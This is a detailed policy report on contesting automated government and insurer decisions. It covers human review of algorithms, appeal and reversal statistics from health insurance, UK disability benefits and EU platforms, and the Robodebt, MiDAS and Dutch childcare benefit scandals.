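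In a much larger example, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that about 85% of the 40,195 claims the software tagged as fraudulent by 2015 were not fraudulent. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. If the two groups of claims were similar, human involvement cut the rate of false findings roughly in half, but the rate was still high.

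But humans don't always defer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. It also cites several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations. Some of these overrides make matters worse. Race, age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges departed from algorithmic advice on sentencing, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

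Psyche goes further and argues that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The claim goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical tools with clinical judgment. In a well-known experiment by Green and Chen, participants assessed defendants with and without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *Man and machine* disagree about whether the score made participants more accurate, but *Man and machine* reports that they still did significantly worse than the algorithm, which partly fits Psyche's claim.

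This is strong evidence against having people use the same information to second-guess the software's predictions. It is much weaker evidence against hearing objections, because a person who objects often supplies new information. Reviewers also don't need good clinical judgment to check simple facts, such as whether two national insurance numbers match.

Two studies suggest that humans can improve decisions when they have more information. In one, described in *Man and machine*, some judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers collected details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, whether there were aggravating circumstances and what a pretrial officer had recommended. A model that included these details was better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the unsuccessful ones'. The successful judges seem to have used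 relevant facts consistently, while the others departed from the algorithm for reasons that the case reports don't explain.

The second study, *Second Opinions*, used data from LendingClub, an online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those a human checked paid significantly higher interest rates. The human adjustments also predicted who would later default, beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers had noticed real risks. Human review improved accuracy without improving results for borrowers as a group. An agency that invites objections should therefore decide in advance whether a review can leave someone worse off, and tell people this before they request one.

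Loan officers show the same mixture. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which officers made better decisions when they didn't automatically agree with the algorithm, even though following it was usually the sensible choice. An officer who disagreed at random would presumably have done worse.

A useful rule would let reviewers overturn the software's decision only if they can name a fact that was missing or wrong, or a rule that the software misapplied. They could overturn a decision because the wages belong to someone else or because the money is back pay, but not because the person seemed honest on the phone. This would exclude some good intuitions along with much of the prejudice.

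### Independence from the first decision

A reviewer who reads "income £3,300, stop payments" before opening Jones's letter is reading in the wrong order, because the letter then has to change the reviewer's mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies: have people form their own judgment before they see the recommendation, require reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, keep workloads low enough to allow thought, and check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

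If an official has to write a paragraph to overturn a decision but only tick a box to uphold it, a busy official will uphold too many. Requiring a paragraph in both cases removes this incentive. This requirement is easy to introduce and probably underused.

Hiding the software's decision from the reviewer is harder with objections than with ordinary decisions. People rarely object to decisions in their favour, so the reviewer knows as soon as the file arrives that the software's decision was a refusal. The agency can still hide the score and the reasoning until the reviewer has looked at the tax record and the payslips. It could also mix in some files from people who haven't objected, so that a file in the queue no longer implies a refusal.

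*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* suggests measuring the problem by checking whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. Researchers can do this without knowing which decision is right. An agency could give two groups of reviewers the same invented claim, labeled "high risk" for one group and "low risk" for the other. If the "high risk" group refused the claim far more often, the score would be strongly influencing the reviewers' decisions. The agency could also put the wrong person's wages into some invented files and count how many reviewers noticed.

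A reviewer's independence depends partly on who employs them. A colleague of the clerk who made the mistake may be reluctant to expose it, and a manager with a savings target may not welcome many reversals. These are reasons to use a third-party reviewer, which many of the holiday-rental hosts wanted.

But an outsider usually takes longer and may not be able to look up the tax record. For a plain mistake such as Jones's, an insider who can see the records and took no part in the first decision seems better than a tribunal. An outsider becomes more valuable if the agency rejects her objection, or if the dispute is about a rule that the agency always interprets in its own favour.

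### Can software review an objection?

Pursuit notes that human review of automated decisions might be too much work for a team of people, which is one argument for having software review objections. If an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and 2% of people object, that is 20,000 objections. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time officials. A benefits agency could afford that, but a social media company that makes millions of decisions a day would need far more reviewers.

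Direct evidence on how accurately AI reviews objections is scarce, since the Amazon test measured only agreement with human reviewers.

Peer review in academic publishing is a partial analogy. For its 2026 conference, the AI association AAAI ran a pilot in which AI reviewed submitted papers alongside human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. Human reviewers said the AI raised points a person would struggle to catch, but missed others a person would probably have caught.

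These were opinions about the reviews, not a check of whether the reviews were correct. A paper also contains most of what its reviewer needs, whereas reviewing an objection may require a phone call to Northgate Logistics. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a tired official with forty files will read a bundle of payslips more carefully than current AI. Software is also easier to test than an official, because an agency can run ten thousand invented objections through it overnight and repeat the test after every change.

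An AI reviewer's independence is more doubtful. Two AI models can rely on the same wrong record, and they can also share weaknesses unrelated to the record. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) compares configurations of AI from one model family on a public-service task, and warns that agreement among them is not independent evidence. An agency that has one model check another from the same company should be equally careful about treating agreement as confirmation.

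Like a human reviewer, software that reviews an objection therefore needs something the first program didn't have, such as the claimant's documents, a second database or the power to ask an employer.

### Combining software and people

Under the routing rule, software grants the objections it can confirm, and officials decide the rest. How well this two-stage review works depends on how independent the officials are.

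Suppose 1,000 people object and half of the objections are valid. Software upholds 60% of the valid objections and 2% of the invalid ones. An official who works independently upholds 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. An official who knows that the software declined to uphold an objection, and gives this too much weight, upholds only 60% of the remaining valid ones and 2% of the invalid ones.

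| Who reviews | Files that officials read | Valid objections refused | Invalid objections upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Software | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Software, then independent officials | 690 | 20 | 59 |
| Software, then deferential officials | 690 | 80 | 20 |

The two-stage review refuses fewer valid objections than officials would by themselves if the officials judge independently of the software, but more if they defer to it. Independent officials also read almost a third fewer files under the two-stage review. Claimants benefit only if the second reviewer does not treat the software's failure to confirm a statement as evidence that the statement is false.

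The third row is also somewhat optimistic because it applies officials' average accuracy to the leftover cases, which are probably harder. Suppose officials working without the software would uphold all 300 of the valid objections that it can confirm, but only 150 of the other 200. They would then refuse 50 valid objections with or without the software, so the two-stage review would save time but would not protect claimants any better.

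Some agencies may prefer a two-stage design, in which software picks out the objections that deserve a human's attention and rejects the others. This is cheaper, but it recreates the hiring system in which no human sees the rejected applicants. *Beyond accuracy* argues more generally that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. The paper's experiment used one task and one model and observed no reviewers, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it. Before sorting objections by an AI's confidence score, an agency would have to show that mistakes are more common when the score is low.

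Some scholars think all this relies too much on reviewing individual cases. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people often can't provide the oversight such policies require, and that agencies should have to show evidence that the oversight works. Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and wants human involvement before, after and "above the loop" instead. Psyche would replace most individual appeals with compulsory audits or an ombudsman, partly because flawed human reviewers could add more errors than they remove if the people who object are mainly well-off families whose children deserved their low grades.

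They are right that a reviewer who handles one file at a time is a poor defence against a system like MiDAS, because somebody had to notice that most of its fraud findings were false and switch it off. But an audit would not restart Jones's payments, and the job seekers valued an audit less than half as much as a re-review. Reviewers' findings are also some of the best data an auditor can get, and only an audit can show whether reviewers are simply agreeing with the system.

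For benefits, then, the routing rule works best when the reviewer is an official who took no part in the first decision. The official should see Jones's evidence before the software's reasons and have the power to look up the tax record and restart the payments. If the official rejects her objection, the next reviewer should work for somebody else. Auditors should regularly recheck a random sample of the results, including the objections that software granted, because people who win by mistake are unlikely to complain.

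## How often do objections and new evidence change decisions?

Most people who could contest a decision don't. Among those who do, the share who win ranges from about one in six to nearly all. The best statistics come from health insurance, disability benefits and social media. Software's role in the decisions differs across these fields, so the figures are only a rough guide to decisions that software makes alone.

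### American health insurance

Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorisation. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, and some 3.6 million were never appealed.

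These averages combine companies with very different rates. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of their appeals, while CVS Health's members appealed 19.9% of refusals. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that its members appealed, which suggests problems with its first decisions.

The kind of care matters too. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed insurers' refusals to approve admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that in June 2024 people appealed 18% of these refusals and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. In a companion review, the rates were 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term hospitals, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation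 and Inspections Data Briefs*. For rehabilitation alone, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests* reports rates from 14% to 86% across insurers.

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84% of respondents used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation. But in Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any refusal based on medical need. This requirement resembles the routing rule for Susan Jones's case, but it doesn't guarantee a careful review.

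Other American programmes have lower reversal rates than Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%.

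The gap between programmes may be due more to the appeal process than to the first decisions. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers examine appeals more closely. Centene reversed over 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but 54% in its marketplace plans. The patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

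### British disability benefits

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of disability or long-term illness. A health professional assesses the claimant, and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then makes the decision (DWP, *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations*, 2026). PIP decisions are therefore mostly human, but they are useful here because DWP tracks claims from the first decision through mandatory reconsideration, its internal review, to the tribunal.

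DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million first PIP decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Claimants asked DWP to reconsider 20% of them, and DWP changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed. About a third of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. DWP conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing, and tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals overturned 67% of the PIP decisions they heard in April to June 2026 and 45% of those on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.

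*What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (Rizzotti and Tomlinson, 2026) points out that internal review keeps many cases away from the tribunal. This could be because review corrects mistakes or because people drop out. If DWP changes 16 of every 100 decisions it reconsiders and 34 people appeal, at least 50 have so far neither won a change nor appealed. Some of them will have accepted that DWP was right, but tribunals side with most people who appeal, so it seems unlikely that nearly all of those who stopped had weak cases.

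People who already receive PIP do better when they contest a review of their award. DWP changed 28% of the review decisions it reconsidered and conceded 45% of appeals. Tribunals overturned the decision in 80% of the appeals they heard. Jones also has an existing payment to lose, so this group is a closer comparison than new applicants.

### Social media in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Over two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms use both software and staff to moderate, but the Act doesn't let them decide complaints by software alone. Platforms were enforcing their own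 terms in 99% of cases, as Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* notes, so the company that wrote the rule usually also decides the complaint.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the more than 1,800 decisions they examined. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, overturned more than three-quarters of the about 1,500 decisions covered in its first report, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*.

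That rate partly reflects how often platforms failed to defend their decisions. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that the centre often ruled for the user when a platform supplied no details. Such rulings are a sensible response to a platform that won't cooperate, but they don't establish that its decision was wrong. YouTube sent no content, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it. In 2026, platforms still withheld the content in the vast majority of account suspensions, according to Appeals Centre Europe.

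The table combines how often people object with how often their objections succeed. PIP decisions include awards that claimants were happy with, so the PIP rows aren't directly comparable with the American ones.

| Decisions | Contested | Changed, of those contested | Changed per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 |
| Skilled nursing refusals, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 171 |
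| First PIP decisions, at reconsideration | 20% | 16% | 32 |
| First PIP decisions, at a tribunal hearing | 7% | 65% of those heard | 30 |
| PIP award reviews, at reconsideration | 12% | 28% | 34 |
| Platform decisions, internal complaints | Unknown | 30% | Unknown |

Tribunal hearings change about as many first PIP decisions as reconsideration does, even though far fewer people reach a hearing, and an agency would miss this if it looked only at reversal rates.

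### What new evidence changes

A reviewer can reverse a decision because of something new, or because they judge the same file differently. Davies (2024), in *Personal Independence Payment*, gave Parliament DWP's unpublished figures on why tribunals had overturned PIP decisions. DWP records one main reason for each case.

| Main reason | 2016 | 2019 | January to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
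| New documents | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| What the claimant said | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| A different conclusion on much the same facts | 18% | 41% | 56% |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 6% |

In 2023, spoken evidence accounted for about 11,800 reversals and new documents for about 300. PIP depends on what a person can do day to day, such as cooking or washing. A panel can learn a lot about that by asking, while a hospital letter may only name the illness. In Jones's dispute, a document is more useful than spoken evidence because a payslip can settle it.

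The 1% probably understates how often documents change decisions. If a claimant sends a convincing medical report with an appeal, DWP can change the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, and the case never appears in these figures. A tribunal may also have relied on both a document and the claimant's answers, with only one recorded as the reason.

In 2023, tribunals most often changed DWP decisions because they reached a different conclusion on much the same facts. In those cases, the person mainly contributed by asking for another decision-maker. Reasonable people can disagree about how much help somebody needs with cooking, so the tribunal isn't necessarily right and DWP wrong. But if a second reading changes that many results, DWP should worry about how consistently its case managers apply the rules.

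In 2019, DWP staff began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award then rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The new approach is the obvious explanation for the increase, but DWP had no comparison group.

By mid-2022 the share had also fallen back to about its 2018 level, although Davies was still describing the approach as DWP's practice in 2024. By then staff were also contacting people before the first decision. They may have been catching the same omissions earlier, in which case a lower reversal rate would reflect better first decisions.

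In American health insurance, missing paperwork seems to explain many reversals. According to Connole, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says insurers often reverse refusals because a doctor's office sends information it left out of the original request. KFF accepts that this could be part of the explanation. If so, the insurer decided correctly on the file it had, as Jones's agency did. The patient still went without treatment they were entitled to, and a phone call before the refusal might have prevented that.

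### Speaking and writing

Law Centre NI (2026) provides figures for comparing oral hearings with appeals decided on paper. They cover benefit appeals in Northern Ireland from April 2025 to March 2026. The percentages below exclude appeals that tribunals adjourned or claimants withdrew.

| Appeals | Won at an oral hearing | Won on paper |
|---|---|---|
| All benefits | 58% | 25% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 67% | 42% |
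| Universal Credit | 44% | 14% |

The gap remains within each of the two largest benefits, so it can't be fully explained by PIP claimants winning more often and preferring hearings. But claimants weren't randomly assigned to hearings or paper decisions. Someone with a strong case and a good adviser may be more likely to ask for a hearing, while someone who has lost hope may let the panel decide on the papers.

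Advice seems to be part of the explanation. Claimants won 69% of appeals when a representative came to the hearing, 44% when they had a representative who didn't come, and 36% when they had none. Again, advisers may choose to attend the cases they expect to win. Speaking probably helps in disputes about disability, where tribunals often credit the claimant's own account, but the true effect is probably smaller than the 33-point gap in the first row.

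### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

An 80% reversal rate would mean that 80% of refusals are wrong only if the people who contest were a random sample of everyone refused and reviewers were always right.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims. People contest 120 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 96 of those (80%). Suppose also that the reviewers make no mistakes and that a fifth of the 880 uncontested refusals are wrong. Then 272 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong (27%). Review corrected 96 of these errors, or about 35%, and 176 remain.

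More generally, let *c* be the share of refusals that people contest, *r* the reversal rate, and *u* the share of uncontested refusals that are wrong. Then:

error rate = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*u*

share of errors corrected = *cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*u*)

The agency knows *c* and *r* from its own records. It doesn't know *u*, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Uncontested refusals that are wrong | Errors left | Error rate | Share of errors corrected |
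|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 44 | 14% | 69% |
| 20% | 176 | 27% | 35% |
| 80% | 704 | 80% | 12% |

All four agencies would report the same reversal rate, even though the first has a nearly perfect appeal system and the last gets most decisions wrong and corrects hardly any of them.

The truth is usually in between. People who know that the agency has made a mistake have more reason to contest, so *u* should be lower than *r*. Ordinary Medicare shows this pattern. In 2022, people appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Perhaps few people appeal a refusal for medical equipment unless they have a good case. But Kaiser had the lowest take-up and the lowest reversal rate among the Medicare Advantage insurers, so low take-up doesn't always mean that only the strongest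 cases are appealed.

*u* is also unlikely to be close to zero. DWP interviewed PIP claimants and found that some didn't contest because they were worn out or thought nothing would change, reasons that have little to do with whether the decision was right. The inspector general drew a similar conclusion from the 95% reversal rate for skilled nursing and raised concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. If even 5% of the 3.6 million unchallenged refusals across Medicare Advantage were wrong, about 180,000 people would have missed care that their plan should have covered.

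An agency can estimate *u* by rechecking a random sample of uncontested refusals. If the true rate were 20%, a sample of 250 cases would usually give an estimate within five percentage points of it. The checkers have to contact people as well as reread the files, because a file like Jones's looks consistent until somebody asks her where she works. The 59% from HMRC's Child Benefit exercise is closer to this kind of estimate than any appeal figure is, because it is a share of everyone whose payments HMRC suspended, including those who would never have complained.

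#### If twice as many people contest

Suppose the agency in the example writes clearer letters, and 240 people contest instead of 120. It still made 272 errors. The result depends on how strong the additional 120 cases are.

| Share of the extra 120 refusals that are wrong | Total reversals | Reversal rate | Errors left | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, like the first group | 192 | 80% | 80 | 71% |
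| 50% | 156 | 65% | 116 | 57% |
| 20%, like the other uncontested refusals | 120 | 50% | 152 | 44% |

In the last row, the reversal rate falls from 80% to 50%, yet the channel corrects 24 more errors than before. First decisions haven't improved and claimants haven't started to waste the agency's time, though a manager who looked only at the rate might conclude either. The share of errors corrected is a better measure, but the agency can't calculate it without checking some cases in which people stayed silent.

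### Appeals drafted with AI

Language models could lead many more people to object, since they make objections much easier to write. KFF describes tools, some of them free, that draft appeal letters from a patient's medical information, the insurance plan's documents and clinical guidelines. Doctors use similar software to prepare requests, so one model may write the request, another may help assess it, and a third may write the appeal.

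The official statistics above don't record how appeals were written, so they can't show what share involve AI or how those appeals fare. British tribunals received 46,000 benefit appeals in April to June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. For PIP, a rise in reconsiderations can explain the increase without any effect from AI. DWP completed 91,000 reconsiderations in the quarter to April, about 27,000 more than a year earlier. If 35% of those extra cases led to an appeal, roughly the usual share, they would produce about 9,400 more appeals, close to the actual rise of about 9,300.

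The calculation is rough, so the closeness of the match is probably partly luck. But requests for reconsideration, where a surge in AI-written objections would appear first, rose by only 10%, while new PIP claims rose by 15%. These figures therefore provide little evidence that AI has made disabled claimants much more likely to object.

We can't learn much about the quality of the new appeals from the success rate yet either. Tribunals overturned the original decision in 60% of the benefit appeals they heard in spring 2026, the same as a year earlier. But cases took 37 weeks on average, so most of these appeals were made before the surge. If many of the new appeals are weak, the rate should start to fall in 2027.

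A drafting tool is probably most useful when an insurer refused coverage because paperwork was missing, since it can compare the plan's criteria with the medical record and identify the missing document. It probably helps less at a PIP hearing, where the panel wants to hear the claimant's own account. It could also do harm by adding a plausible symptom that the claimant doesn't have, which a panel member might then ask about.

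Reviewers have no good reason to reject an objection because a model wrote it. Many people with strong cases write badly, and a fluent letter was never good evidence of anyone's income. It makes more sense to ask people which fact they dispute and what evidence they have, as on the form with a box beside each figure, and to check that evidence, so that long letters matter less.

An agency could measure the effect in a trial by offering a drafting tool to a random half of the people it refuses, then comparing how many in each half object and how many win. If the tool doubled the objection rate, and the extra cases were no more likely to contain an error than the average uncontested refusal, officials would read 120 more objections per 1,000 refusals and find 24 more errors. At the earlier figure of £15 a check, the extra checks would cost £1,800, or £75 for each error corrected, which is much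 less than one month of Jones's benefit.

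## When does the chance to give evidence become a burden?

When an agency invites Susan Jones to correct her file, it also gives her work to do. If it will stop her payments unless it hears from her by 7 July, she has to find a payslip and send it in time, even if the agency had poor reasons for writing to her. In the 2010s, authorities in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands put many people in this position. All three let people send in evidence, but each still wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of people or more.

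### Robodebt

People on Australian income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office separately receives earnings figures from employers. From 2004 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Its staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest and could require employers to supply missing details.

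In 2015 the department began replacing this process with the scheme now known as Robodebt. Australia's acting ombudsman investigated after many people complained. In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) reports that the department expected to save work mainly by sending letters automatically, having people enter their own earnings online and no longer asking employers for information. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before.

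The letters told people that their tax records didn't match the earnings they had reported, and at first gave them 21 days to confirm or update the figures. If they didn't reply, or left gaps, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights of the job and used the result to calculate a debt. It also added a 10% recovery fee if they didn't reply. Until January 2017 the letters left out the phone number of the team that could help, and they didn't mention that people could ask for more time. The department later allowed 28 days, used registered post and stopped automatically charging the fee to people who hadn't replied.

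### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 the person earns that fortnight. (The real rules are more complicated.) A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Her tax record shows $26,000 from the warehouse but wrongly lists the job as lasting all year, so the software calculates her earnings as $1,000 in every fortnight.

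| Each fortnight | While working | While claiming |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the software assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not claimed | $100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $450 |

The $100 comes from $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100). Over 13 fortnights, the alleged overpayment is $5,850, or $6,435 with the recovery fee, although she owes nothing.

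A false debt like this can arise without a wrong end date. A casual worker who stays with one employer all year, but gets shifts in only half the fortnights and claims benefits in the others, would be given the same debt even if the tax record were accurate. An expert who reported to the later royal commission makes a similar point about averaging in Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. Students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings over a tax year, the expert writes, because it doesn't match the academic year.

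Averaging can also work in a person's favour. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next is due $550 and then $500. If the software averaged those earnings to $100 a fortnight, it would calculate $550 for both and miss a $50 overpayment. Glenn found that averaging helped some people, but the department had never modelled how often it made debts too high or too low.

### What people had to prove

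One complainant, whom Glenn calls Ms H, had left a business in November 2010, but her tax record showed her working there for the whole financial year. She didn't respond to the first letter, and the software calculated that she owed $5,874.53. She then sent bank statements and her employment contract. Staff wanted payslips and a certificate from the employer, which had since changed hands several times. When she asked the department to contact the business, an official told her this was her responsibility. The department had already contacted the business in December 2010 and confirmed that she had left, and a note of this was still on her record. The department cancelled the debt in January 2017, after a debt collector had demanded the full amount.

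Replying on time didn't always help. Mr S, a security guard with irregular shifts, saw the correct total for the year on the website and accepted it. The software averaged the total and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't work out where to enter them. She asked for a reassessment online and says a text message upholding the debt arrived at 2 a.m. the next day. A specialist who looked at her payslips cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

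In 2016 the department was writing to people to ask about their earnings in 2010–11, and many no longer had the documents. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, and the department had at first said six months on its own website.

Glenn nevertheless considered the debts accurate on the information the department had, and thought it reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy. It was reasonable to ask, but calling the debts accurate is too generous. The department lacked information partly because it had stopped asking employers for it, and an annual total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

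The Federal Court was later much stricter, declaring in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) that a debt decision was invalid if it relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person's income was steady. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so people could win their own cases while the software kept raising the same kind of debt against others.

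### What the remedies required

The government withdrew the averaged debts, promised to refund what it had collected and paid a further $112 million in the 2021 settlement. A royal commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation. People who had repaid money can take a fixed $1,750 without sending evidence, but anyone who wants more for lost income or psychiatric illness has to document the loss. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

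The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would lose their compensation unless they registered by 6 March 2026, but Beach later accepted those who had registered by 15 May.

The first settlement paid nothing to about 202,000 people, largely because their debts were based on payslips and other information they had supplied. Murphy thought their claims were weak, since the department had used accurate figures. That is a defensible reading of the law, but it had an odd result. The government refunded debts based on averaged income, even though it maintained that some of those people had been overpaid. An overpaid person who ignored the letter could therefore get the money back, while one who answered it honestly still had to pay.

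### Questionnaires in Michigan

Michigan's MiDAS asked people to explain their intentions as well as their earnings. According to the claimants' allegations, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. The software also spread wages evenly across the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt did across a year.

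Fraud requires intent, and failing to answer a questionnaire is very poor evidence of intent, because someone who never opened the account can't be told apart from someone with something to hide. Yet the consequences were worse than in Australia, because the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Psyche reports that the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million. When an agency makes money from findings of fraud, it has little reason to make sure people receive its questionnaires.

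About 85% of MiDAS's automated fraud findings, covering about 34,000 claims, were false. Michigan stopped making such findings automatically in 2015, later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement with people whose money it had seized.

### Missing documents in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims afterwards. A risk-scoring model selected some claims for checking, but officials made the decisions. Parents had to produce documents such as a childcare contract, invoices and proof that they had paid their own share of the cost.

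In 2014 the office stopped payments to families who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. The Dutch National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017). The office had stopped the money before establishing whether the individual parents had done anything wrong, and parents who sent documents often couldn't find out what was still missing. Parents had to meet the deadlines in the office's letters, but the office took far longer than the law allowed to answer their objections.

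A small gap in the paperwork could cost a family its whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parents could prove only €9,500 of the cost. A proportional rule would have reduced the benefit by 5%, or €400, but the tax office would have reclaimed all €8,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years, until October 2019, so even parents who could afford to go to court usually lost.

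A parliamentary inquiry blamed officials, legislators and judges in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), and the government resigned a few weeks later. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised many more. Each is entitled to at least €30,000.

### The common mechanism

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
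|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter about a mismatch with tax records | An online or posted questionnaire | A request for documents, sometimes after payments had stopped |
| Evidence demanded | Earnings for each fortnight, often with payslips | An account of earnings and intentions | Contracts, invoices and proof of payment |
| Deadline | 21 days, later 28 | 10 days | Set in each letter |
| Effect of silence | A debt based on averaged income, often with a 10% fee | A finding of fraud and a penalty | Loss of the whole benefit |
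| Number affected | About 433,000 people | About 34,000 false automated findings | At least 26,000 parents |
| Later remedy | Refunds and two settlements | Refunds and a settlement | At least €30,000 per parent |

In each case, the authority had reason to ask a question but not enough evidence to take money. It asked, then treated a missing or incomplete answer as the evidence it still needed.

The burden of proof determines who has to find the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough. Robodebt shifted both burdens to the recipient. According to a passage of the royal commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, staff used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and ask employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, unconfirmed tax data was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient contradicted it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt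 Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* calls this a reversal of the onus of proof and points out that the department had the power to obtain the documents it was demanding.

The change also removed a useful limit on which cases the department pursued. When each discrepancy took up an official's time, the department had to pick the most suspicious ones. Once the recipient did most of the work, sending another letter took the department almost no effort, so it could pursue weak cases along with strong ones.

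The Dutch affair fits this pattern less well, because parents had always had to justify their claims. The tax office made that burden much heavier by acting on suspicion, failing to explain what evidence was missing, and reclaiming far more than the gaps warranted.

### Who manages to answer

Better letters would have helped in all three systems, but many people need more than information. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking public housing or rent vouchers near Boston, and people seeking title to land near Chennai in southern India. They also interviewed officials, lawyers and charity workers. Software didn't make the decisions they studied, so the difficulties they describe can exist without automation.

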